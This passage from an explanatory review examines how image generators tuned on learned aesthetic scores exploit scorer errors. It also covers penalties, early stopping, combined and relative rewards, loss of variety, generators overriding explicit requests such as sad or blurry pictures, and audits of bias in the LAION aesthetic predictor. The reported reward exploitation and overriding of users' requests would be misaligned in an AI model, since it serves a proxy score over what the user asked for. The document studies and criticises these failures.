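| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.02 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
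| SRPO | 0.289 | 6.19 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised all four learned scores in the table, including the three that were held out, but annotators rated fewer pictures excellent after tuning with either method than before. Shen and colleagues describe DanceGRPO's pictures as too glossy, with bright outlines around objects. Both methods lowered the generator's score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, but that test does not measure how good a picture looks.

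Some of these differences are small. If the percentages count pictures, 5.3 and 3.1 percent of 500 are about 26 and 15 pictures, a gap that could partly be chance. SRPO's improvement is far too large to be chance. Yet SRPO left the HPSv2.1 reward unchanged at 0.289, so anyone who compared generators by that score alone would have seen no difference between SRPO's pictures and the untuned generator's.

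Yan and colleagues also report that people preferred SGPO's pictures to those of other generators, including two tuned with rival methods. But the reward in that test was PickScore, so it does not show how people would have judged the pictures in the paper's matched comparison of aesthetic scores.

### Penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the most common remedy. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed the rise in reward but did not prevent exploitation. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar flaws. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays the problem, though they give no figures for this result.

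This is what we would expect from the model in which a score is quality plus an error of equal variance. With a penalty of weight β, the best generator's average score is 2/β above the original's, and its average quality is 1/β above. A larger β keeps the generator closer to the original, but half of the improvement in score is error at every β.

A strong penalty can still limit rare exploits. If the glow adds 8 points and starts out in 1 percent of pictures, the best generator would put it in 97 percent of its pictures with β = 1, but in only 7 percent with β = 4. The average gain in quality would also fall, from 1 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty, together with a limit on how much each update could change the generator, delayed exploitation. They consider such measures essential.

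Delaying exploits is most useful if the developer stops training in time. Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping because exploits can take over in a long enough run, even when several rewards are combined. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the reward may still be rising.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how quickly scores can change during tuning. They tuned a generator to raise only its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and tracked its scores from two preference models, HPS and HP. HPS belongs to the same series as HPSv3, and HP comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

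| Training steps | CLIP (the reward) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the gain in CLIP score almost without lowering the other two scores. Between steps 300 and 400, the reward rose by less than 1 percentage point while HP fell by more than 3. A developer who checked a held-out score every 100 steps could have noticed this. But in Shen and colleagues' test, ReFL and DanceGRPO raised the aesthetic score, PickScore and ImageReward, so a developer who relied on those three would have had no reason to stop. Showing samples to people at each checkpoint is slower but safer.

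Ba and colleagues object that early stopping leaves the cause in place. They instead partly automated the detection and correction of exploits. They collected pictures from the early stages of several exploits, had a language model that accepts images summarise the signs, and used that model to watch for them during training. When it detects an exploit, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This could catch familiar exploits sooner, but it might miss a new kind that doesn't match the summary.

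### Several rewards at once

One scorer may overrate a picture that another does not, so developers often combine scores. In the best-of-100 example, averaging two scorers with independent errors would raise the winner's quality from 1.8 to 2.0. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, quality would barely rise, because the average would still contain most of the error. A second scorer is therefore most useful if it was built from different data and measures something different.

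When Liang and colleagues tuned a generator only for GenEval, which tests whether the right objects are present, it often drew the requested objects but simplified or left out the background, which GenEval does not check. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward brought back richer scenes. It delayed and reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

A model tuned for several rewards at once also scores lower on each than a model tuned for that reward alone. When Liang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 for one reward at a time, it reached 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPSv2.1. Tuned for both and CLIP together, it reached 0.924 and 0.313. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so part of the gap may come from slower learning rather than a real conflict between the rewards.

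Some combinations of scores only balance one bias against another. HPSv2.1 tends to favour oversaturated pictures, while a CLIP score tends to favour underexposed ones. Shen and colleagues found that pairing them produced a compromise between the two effects but removed neither. The result also depends on the weight given to each score, which developers have to find by trial and error.

Ba and colleagues also object to weighted sums. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score varied from prompt to prompt. They argue that a single target for all prompts pushes some pictures beyond the best score they can legitimately reach. But the formula they criticise subtracts the weighted scores from a constant, and the constant does not affect the direction of training. Their better point is that training keeps pushing for higher scores on a prompt such as "a plain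 grey wall" even when its pictures have little room to improve, so the easiest way to raise the score may be to exploit an error in the scoring.

Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates several candidate pictures and picks out those that no other candidate matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the weaker candidates towards these. They also count how many pictures improve on every score at once, because an average can rise while many individual pictures get worse. 48 percent of pictures improved on both of two scores, but only 17 percent improved on all four. People preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the preference comes from avoiding exploits and how much from other improvements.

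### Relative rewards

SRPO, the method that did so well with Shen and colleagues' annotators, uses a relative reward. It scores the same picture twice, with different words added to the prompt, and takes the difference. For CLIP-based scorers, the score is roughly the product of an image embedding f and a text embedding C, so the reward is

r = f · C₁ − f · C₂ = f · (C₁ − C₂).

C₁ might come from a prompt with "realistic photo" added, and C₂ from one with "computer graphics" added. Suppose a glossy picture scores 0.30 with the first and 0.31 with the second, while a natural-looking one scores 0.28 and 0.25. The ordinary score would favour the glossy picture, but the relative reward, which subtracts the second score from the first, is higher for the natural-looking one (0.03 against −0.01). If the scorer adds the same points for gloss whatever the prompt, the subtraction cancels them.

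The best evidence for this idea is a comparison within the same experiment. When Shen and colleagues used their training method with an ordinary reward, annotators rated 3.9 percent of the pictures excellent overall, compared with 5.3 percent for the untuned generator. With the relative reward, they rated 29.4 percent excellent. However, realism was one of the main qualities the annotators judged, and the added words were meant to favor realism. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing what the scorer rewards rather than from cancelling its errors. Another limitation is that the method's developers ran the test themselves.

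The approach works only if the scorer recognises the added words. "Cyberpunk" was rare in the scorer's training data, and tuning towards it left grid-like patterns in the pictures. Annotators mostly rated the results about the same as the untuned generator's. An aesthetic predictor scores a picture without using the prompt, so changing the words would not affect its score. For these predictors, Shen and colleagues compared each picture with a slightly noisy copy, and show examples in which this reduced visible flaws.

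### Changing which steps the reward affects

Shen and colleagues and Yan and colleagues suspect that the late steps of noise removal are especially easy to exploit. By then the composition is fixed, so the quickest way to raise the score is to alter colour and texture. Shen and colleagues tested this with 200 prompts and three versions of FLUX, one tuned on the early steps, one on the late steps and one on all of them. For each prompt, they asked annotators to check whether any of the three pictures looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, and to mark the worst. Annotators marked pictures from the late-step version much more often than those from the early-step version, and they also marked many from the version tuned on all the steps.

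Yan and colleagues' SGPO gives each stage of generation its own reward. Early on, it rewards moving away from pure noise. The aesthetic score counts only in the middle, where SGPO also rewards variation between steps that improves the match with the prompt. At the end, it rewards staying close to what the original generator would have made. This may explain why SGPO did comparatively little damage at the same aesthetic score. Yan and colleagues still saw some decline late in training, and they describe the method as largely robust only while the aesthetic score stays below 7.

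### Regularised noise

When search adjusts the starting noise, the noise can stop looking random. A generator learns to start from random noise, so a patterned start can produce an unrealistic picture. Regularisation penalises departures from randomness, but the simplest versions check only whether the values have the right average and spread. A checkerboard of 1s and −1s passes that check perfectly despite its regular pattern, just as the black-and-white checkerboard had the same pixel entropy as scattered dots.

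Hwang and colleagues also check the frequencies in the noise, which can reveal repeating patterns. In one test, they started with a checkerboard and used several penalties to try to turn it into noise. After 10,000 steps, the penalties based only on the values left strong traces of the checkerboard. Their own penalty removed the pattern, and the resulting picture of a guitar looked clean.

Hwang and colleagues then repeated the search for a higher aesthetic score with this penalty in place. The aesthetic score rose further than with the other penalties they tested, and the held-out scores were also higher. The penalty keeps the search among starting points that the generator handles well, but it does not correct the scorer, so a generator that makes glossy pictures from ordinary noise could still be steered towards gloss. They also warn that a low penalty does not guarantee that the noise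 is random, so the penalty is a proxy too. They judged the pictures by learned scores and by example, without a panel of people.

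## Do optimised scores make pictures look alike?

A generator can lose variety in three ways. With repetition, someone who asks ten times for a lighthouse gets much the same lighthouse every time. With a house style, pictures for unrelated prompts, such as a lighthouse, a wedding and a bowl of soup, all have the same golden light and blurred background. With overriding, someone who asks for a dim, blurry lighthouse gets a bright, sharp one. These problems can occur separately, since a generator could draw ten very different lighthouses, all in golden light.

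Raising a score can increase or reduce variety. In the earlier seascape example, 10 percent of pictures showed a sunset before tuning, so the chance that exactly one of two random seascapes showed a sunset was 18 percent. Mild tuning (β = 0.5) raises the share of sunsets to 45 percent and that chance to about 50 percent. Strong tuning (β = 0.1) makes nearly every seascape a sunset, and the chance drops below 0.1 percent. If sunsets also raise the scores of deserts and street scenes, strong tuning will add them there too, giving the generator a house style.

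### How researchers measure variety

To measure repetition, researchers make several pictures for one prompt and average the differences between them. Comparing pixels would be misleading. If a checkerboard moves sideways by one square, every pixel changes colour, but the pattern looks the same. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure from 2018, instead compares how a neural network trained to recognise objects responds to the two pictures. The distance between pictures x and y is roughly

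d(x, y) = Σ w_k [f_k(x) − f_k(y)]²,

where f_k is the strength of feature k, such as an edge or a furry texture. The program compares the features at each position and averages the result over the picture. The weights w_k come from an experiment in which people judged which of two altered image patches looked closer to the original. The distance is 0 for identical pictures and grows as they look more different.

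Researchers can average this distance over pairs from the same prompt (LPIPS-P) or over all pairs (LPIPS-A). Suppose a generator makes two cats from one prompt and two giraffes from another. The two cats are 0.4 apart, as are the two giraffes, and each cat is 0.7 from each giraffe. LPIPS-P is 0.4, and LPIPS-A is (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.7)/6 = 0.6. LPIPS-P is low when pictures from the same prompt look alike. A low LPIPS-A can also mean that the cats have started to look like the giraffes.

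Neither average shows what the pictures have in common. Pictures of a cat and a giraffe can have the same glossy finish and still be far apart by LPIPS, so LPIPS can miss a shared style. LPIPS can also rise because some of the pictures are broken. Other measures of variety have similar limits. *POET* (2025) used one called ICAD, which runs from 0 to 1, on pictures that FLUX made for 1,000 photo captions. The paper also shows examples, including very similar pictures made from a prompt about two competing teddy bears.

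### Variety while the LAION score rises

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked how varied the pictures were as they raised the LAION aesthetic score. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, three times with each method. Their method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures and training the generator on them. DAV-KL adds a KL penalty, and DAS searches without training the generator.

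| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

Every method that changed the generator reduced variety, by 11 to 40 percent. Pictures of different animals must have become more alike, because repetition within each prompt could not cause drops this large. With 40 prompts and the same number of pictures for each, fewer than 1 pair in 40 shares a prompt, so LPIPS-A would fall by less than 3 percent even if all the pictures for each prompt became identical. Lee and colleagues show examples from DDPO and DRaFT in which different animals have the same kind of background.

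DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but DRaFT lost 29 percent of the variety and DAS lost none. A higher score therefore does not require more uniform pictures, at least at this level and by this measure. Search takes extra computation for every picture, so developers have a reason to prefer tuning.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the tuning methods to how each measures the gap between the generator and its target. Suppose the target is half paintings and half photographs, and the generator makes only photographs. The usual KL divergence averages over the generator's own pictures and gives a modest penalty of log(1/0.5) = 0.69. DAV averages over the pictures its search finds, and gives an infinite penalty to a generator that could never make the paintings. This discourages the generator from dropping any kind of picture. But DAV also does more searching than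 the other methods, so the table does not show how much of its advantage comes from the different penalty.

Lee and colleagues ran each method only three times, and the variety of TDPO's pictures differed a lot between runs. The comparison favoured DDPO and DRaFT because it used the last version of each before heavy over-optimisation, and longer tuning would have made both look worse.

### When the prompt asks for an unattractive picture

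LPIPS cannot detect overriding, because it compares pictures with one another, not with the request. Guo and colleagues designed a test for overriding and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took 300 random captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four qualities from a list of 12 that included lighting, colour and detail, and looked up how VisionReward's labelling guide describes a bad rating on each. A language model, Qwen3-VL, combined the caption and these faults into a new prompt, which might describe a blurry, badly lit pizza. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the new prompt.

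Guo and colleagues first tested the scorers by giving each one the unconventional prompt with both pictures and counting how often it gave the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt better. BLIP and CLIP, the two caption-matching networks, were not trained on people's preferences.

| Scorer | Chose the better match |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
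| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy picture with poor lighting. The picture with those qualities scored 0.17, and a clean picture made from the plain caption scored 11.56.

The matching networks handled the prompts, so the prompts cannot simply have been too hard to interpret. ImageReward builds on BLIP, and several of the other scorers build on CLIP, so training on preferences seems to have made these networks worse at the task. There is no such comparison for HPSv3, which builds on Qwen2-VL.

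Guo and colleagues also report a second accuracy measure, and the two together imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly 90% or more of the pairs. A scorer that simply gave ugly pictures higher scores would therefore have done very well. The test is good evidence that HPSv3 gives polished pictures higher scores even when the prompt asks for something else, but weaker evidence that BLIP's scores reflected what each prompt asked for.

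### Do tuned generators override requests?

Guo and colleagues then used HPSv3 to measure conventional polish, scoring both pictures against the plain caption. If a generator follows an unconventional prompt, its picture should score much lower than the plain picture. The first column below is the reported score plus the reported difference.

| Generator | Plain prompt | Unconventional prompt | Difference |
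|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| FLUX Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

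DanceFlux is FLUX Dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score as rewards. Its pictures for unconventional prompts scored higher than FLUX Dev's pictures for plain prompts. For about 64 percent of the prompts, the picture DanceFlux made from the unconventional version matched the request no better than the picture it made from the plain version.

The other two comparisons are less clear. Playground, which Guo and colleagues treat as an aesthetically tuned variant of SDXL, had about the same difference as SDXL. Its pictures scored higher on both kinds of prompt, perhaps because it draws better in general, but it followed unconventional requests significantly less often. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore made more polished pictures than the original and did not follow significantly fewer requests (p = 0.57).

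### Sad, angry and frightened faces

Guo and colleagues ran a simpler test of emotion. They used Google's Nano Banana to make pictures of happy people and then change the emotion to sadness, anger or fear, with everything else meant to stay the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, a scorer was right if it scored the edited picture higher than the happy one.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
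|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

For anger, HPSv3 gave the happy face the higher score four times out of five. An illustrator who used it to choose among pictures for a story about a quarrel would tend to end up with smiling people.

To test whether generators have the same bias, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and made four versions of each, each with a different emotion. They cropped the faces from the generated images and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, compared with 0.50 for FLUX Dev. But it scored only 0.27 for angry faces, 0.33 for frightened ones and 0.36 for sad ones, while FLUX Dev scored about 0.5 for all three. For these three emotions, DanceFlux often produced neutral or cheerful people instead.

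HPSv2 selected the right emotion more often than not, but the generator tuned on a version of it mostly failed to produce it. Tuning may have amplified a fairly weak preference, as it did with the sunsets. However, the test used only 30 prompts, and BLIP was the only model used to judge the results. Guo and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found that image generators tended to produce negative content, so the bias towards cheerfulness may be specific to heavily tuned generators.

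### Scores of real photographs and paintings

Generated pictures might score poorly for reasons unrelated to style, so Guo and colleagues also tested photographs from AVA. They used language models to find 2,928 that seemed deliberately unconventional, for example with motion blur or heavy grain. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 then scored both against the full prompt, which included the style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged film.

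This comparison pairs an unconventional photograph with a clean generated image, so the pictures differ both in style and in whether they were generated. HPSv3 might score generated images higher than photographs in general. Clean photographs of the same subjects would have shown how much of the gap comes from style.

Paintings also scored poorly. Guo and colleagues captioned about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS and found an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would place them tenth out of 12 on HPSv3's public ranking of image generators from August 2025. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while generated images that HPSv3 rates highly score 10 to 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so bad captions do not explain the low scores.

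The ranking is less damning than it looks, because HPSv3 learned from pairs of pictures for the same prompt, and that training doesn't determine how a picture for one prompt should score against a picture for another. The generators in the ranking used prompts other than the paintings' captions. Comparing the paintings with pictures generated from their captions would be fairer, although people might still prefer the generated version of a minor nineteenth-century landscape.

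### Weaknesses of the main test

In the test with 300 prompts, Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and picked the picture that matched each one better, so a misinterpretation of "flat lighting", for example, could have affected both steps. Guo and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones and got a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that high, judging errors would not easily explain a result as lopsided as HPSv3's. Small differences between the other scorers are less reliable.

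The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. The prompts ask for faults taken from another scorer's list of what makes a picture bad, and the program combined these faults at random. A photographer who wants blur usually has a reason, perhaps to show speed, and would not add muddy colours at random. Using the list guarantees that the prompts conflict with popular taste, as the test requires, but the results do not show how often people who use image generators run into the problem. The emotion tests help here, because a request for a sad face is ordinary.

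Another objection is that many of these qualities are technical defects that a good tool should correct. Guo and colleagues reply that only lack of clarity might count as a defect, and that artists often use even blur deliberately. This is convincing when the prompt explicitly asks for blur, but it would not justify giving blurry pictures to someone who had not asked for them.

### Krea's account of the "AI look"

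In July 2025, Krea, which makes image-generation tools, released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. The Krea team wanted to avoid the "AI look", a style that many people recognise at a glance. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a reader's notes on the team's account, lists the signs of this look as overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions and colours that are too bright or saturated.

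The team partly blamed developers' focus on abilities that are easy to test, such as counting objects and writing legible text, rather than on style. It also blamed their use of aesthetic scorers to choose training pictures. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the team's view that such scorers help remove bad images but add hidden biases when developers rely on them to find good ones. The team thought LAION's predictor favoured women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Taylor and colleagues' audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), supports the point about women. According to the reader's notes, many scorers also build on versions of CLIP that process only small images, so they struggle to rank the detailed pictures that newer generators make.

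The team argues that tuning a generator on everybody's choices can average out their tastes. If half of its users love stark black-and-white photographs and the other half love saturated fantasy art, the generator may produce something in between that nobody loves. More data helps with anatomy or spelling, where there is a right answer, but mixing more people's tastes can make this problem worse. The team therefore tuned on its own taste, starting from a raw version of FLUX that had not yet gone through the usual tuning and using fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures, as Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes.

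According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, people rated the resulting model higher than earlier open generators and level with one of the company's closed ones, but this is the developers' claim about their own product. Guo and colleagues' tests give some independent support, since FLUX Krea followed unconventional prompts better than the other FLUX versions. The researchers suggest that this may be because it started from a raw model or because its tuning did not aim at an average taste. Separating these explanations would require tuning the same raw model on a broad set of preferences and comparing the results.

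Tuning a generator on one team's taste gives it a more distinctive house style, but pictures as a whole become more varied only if people use many generators with different tastes. For its next series, the company aimed for a wide range within one model. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, and never to show the generator high-scoring images more often. They sampled from clusters of similar images so that rare subjects would not disappear. They also kept AI-generated pictures out of the main training data because they found that even a small share biased the generator's output.

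### Convergence without an aesthetic score

Pictures can also become alike when nobody is trying to raise a score. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to a model that describes images, LLaVA. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, at seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

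One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal, then moved to people reading in a library and then to a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music".

The number 12 is not strong evidence by itself, because the method will divide almost any collection into groups. Some groups are also broad, such as domestic scenes and food, or landscapes and animals. The final pictures are more persuasive, since the same few scenes keep appearing. Comparing how far apart the runs were at the start and at the end would measure the convergence more directly.

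Hintze thinks the main cause is the training data. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* quotes him as saying that what the training images have in common is "what we take pictures of". The set-up probably contributed too, because a 50-word description leaves out most of a picture and the generator has to fill the gaps with whatever is most typical. The instructions also asked for "vivid, artistic" descriptions, which might add a storm to any picture of a lighthouse.

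A later study of such loops, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), reports that from about the second round, each picture closely resembled the one before it. This shows that loops settle quickly, but not that different loops settle on the same thing, since a loop that kept redrawing its first picture perfectly would give the same result.

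These loops show that convergence does not require a score, but scores could still have played a part. The developers of the Stable Diffusion 1 series filtered training images by aesthetic score, and Hintze and colleagues used a generator from that series in a second experiment, which combined four generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator for only 0.2 percent. One generator had been built to make attractive pictures, and it did not stand out. But these figures concern how much the descriptions changed each round, not where the loops ended up, so an aesthetic generator could still have made the final pictures prettier.

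Guo and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium isolate the effect of the score better. Two versions of the model were tuned with the same method, Flow-GRPO, one on GenEval and the other on PickScore, so they differ mainly in the reward. With GenEval, which does not measure looks, the average polish of the unconventional pictures hardly changed, from 6.5 to 6.6. With PickScore it rose to 10.7. The preference-based reward, rather than tuning itself, therefore pushed the pictures towards conventional beauty. PrefFlux is a partial exception. Its developers tuned it to follow complicated prompts, but its unconventional pictures still became somewhat more polished than FLUX Dev's.

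### Is a popular default a problem?

Developers can defend a house style as a sensible default. If a prompt is only "a dog in a park", the generator has to choose the lighting and style. The single choice that most people like will disappoint the fewest users. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour popular taste when the user has not specified anything, but they object to overriding explicit requests.

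Even without an explicit request, the defence works less well when a program offers several pictures at once. Suppose 60 percent of users want a glossy dog, 25 percent a grainy one and 15 percent a drawing. If the program offers only one picture, a glossy dog is the best choice because it satisfies the most users. But four glossy dogs still satisfy only 60 percent, while two glossy dogs, a grainy one and a drawing satisfy everybody.

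Guo and colleagues also argue that many people use image generators for control, as they would use Photoshop, and that a tool should not replace what its user asked for. They fear that users who keep getting polished pictures will learn to see their own taste as mistaken, which they call "reversed alignment". They connect this with value capture, in which a simple number displaces the richer value it stands for. It is plausible that users adapt this way, but the experiments measured pictures and scores and did not follow users over time.

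Nano Banana's results suggest that developers do not have to choose between attractive defaults and obedience to prompts, which weakens the defence. Its plain pictures scored 12.1, about the same as FLUX Dev's, while its unconventional pictures scored 2.7, far lower than FLUX Dev's 9.1. These unconventional pictures also matched their prompts well when measured with BLIP, so they were not simply failures. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image also does well on both kinds of prompt. Google and OpenAI do not publish enough for outsiders to know whether they tuned these systems on aesthetic scores or how they preserved the systems' range.

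A generator that follows unusual requests can still produce similar images when the prompt is open-ended. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators picture abstract ideas, includes three attempts by GPT-Image-2 at "marriage" and three at "freedom". It repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom, while other generators produced different images. Three attempts are too few to measure anything precisely, and a ring is a reasonable symbol for marriage. But a user who wanted a less conventional image, such as a couple washing up together, would have had to ask for it.

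## Whose taste do the scores carry?

Most of the people whose ratings trained the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues tested whether the predictor gives higher scores to the art and people such raters might be expected to like. They audited it on three collections: web images LAION had selected with it, public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and paintings from WikiArt. In each collection, they compared images scoring at least 6.5, a common threshold for fine-tuning data, with the rest.

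### Captions and websites

The web collection contains about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, and some 625,000 of them reach 6.5. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that describe groups of people. They then calculated each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether the word is more common above the threshold than chance would predict:

PMI = log (share of captions with the word at 6.5 and above / share of captions with the word in the whole collection).

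If 1 percent of all captions contain a word and 2 percent of the top captions do, the word's PMI is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A word that is equally common in both has a PMI of 0, and a word that is rarer in the top captions has a negative PMI.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms. Words for men and for LGBTQ people became rarer above the threshold. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass it than captions that mentioned Jews or Muslims. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to pass than those that mentioned Latin American, Caucasian or European people.

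PMI is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many pictures are involved. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, which means they appeared about 39 percent as often as expected if the logarithms are natural, or 52 percent if they are to base 2. But "white" appeared in 9,617 of the top captions and "Latino" in only 26. "Transgender" appeared in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. Counts this small make the ratios unreliable, but they show that a generator fine-tuned on this set would be trained on hardly any pictures captioned with these rarer terms. Even "woman" and "women" appeared in only 15,706 captions, about 2.5 percent of the set.

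Captions also don't reliably indicate who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention that someone is white, so the low figure for "Caucasian" does not show that white faces score badly. "White" can also describe a wall or a wedding dress, and "African" can describe a sunset. The result for women is harder to explain away, but it is also based on the words in captions. Scoring matched portraits of men and women would test this more directly.

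The top-rated images come from fewer websites than the rest. The 25 most common websites supply about 36 percent of the whole collection, and many of them are online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Among images scored above 6.5, the top 25 supply about 52 percent. Twelve of these 25 are not among the leading sources for the whole collection, and they are mostly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. One would hope for this from an aesthetic filter, since people tend to upload their best pictures to such sites. But the artists did not agree to have their work selected, and Taylor and colleagues note that image generators have already taken some of their work away. They also do not think that women benefit from being selected more often, because people use image generators to make sexual pictures of women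 without their consent.

### The Metropolitan Museum

Only 177 of the museum's 249,351 images scored 6.5 or more. The table shows ten of its 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
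| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor scores art according to white, Western taste, and they call this its "imperial gaze". The first five departments in the table account for 97 percent of the images that scored 6 or more, and nothing from Africa, Oceania, Egypt or the Islamic world reached 6.5.

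However, the departments differ in the kinds of things they hold as well as in where those things came from. A photograph of a painting looks like a painting, while a photograph of a vase shows a single object, usually against a plain background. Greek and Roman art is a foundation of the Western tradition, yet it has the lowest median score in the museum. The fairest comparison is between European sculpture and decorative arts and the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, because both departments consist largely of objects. Their medians are almost identical. In the European department, 12 of 37,709 images scored 6 or more. At that rate the other department would have about two, so its count of zero could easily be chance.

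Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern. That preference seems to explain most of the contrast between paintings and objects. Islamic art is harder to judge, because the department holds painted manuscripts as well as ceramics and carpets, and the audit did not score them separately. The result matters more than the reason to a developer who filters images, because a filter that favours flat pictures will remove nearly all of a people's finest art if that art consists of masks and textiles.

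Flatness is not enough for a high score either. Drawings and Prints is the largest department, but only 13 of its images reached 6.5, perhaps because so many are sketches or black-and-white engravings. The 177 top images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two nineteenth-century Japanese landscape artists, made 55 of them.

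The high scores for Hokusai's prints seem to count against the charge of Western bias. Taylor and colleagues reply that Western artists have been fascinated by "eastern" art for centuries, so a liking for Hokusai may itself be a Western taste. That is plausible, as Monet collected Japanese prints. But if high scores for European and Japanese art both count as signs of Western taste, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. The subject matter could also explain the scores, since the predictor also gives high scores to landscapes by Western painters. To separate the two explanations, one could compare the scores of Hokusai's landscapes with those of Japanese prints of actors, and with those of Chinese landscapes that are less familiar in the West.

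### Picasso below the Paris boulevards

WikiArt avoids the problem of objects, because nearly everything in it is a flat picture. Most of its 81,444 images are by Western artists who worked between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, so it shows which kinds of Western art the predictor scores higher.

| Genre, style or artist | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
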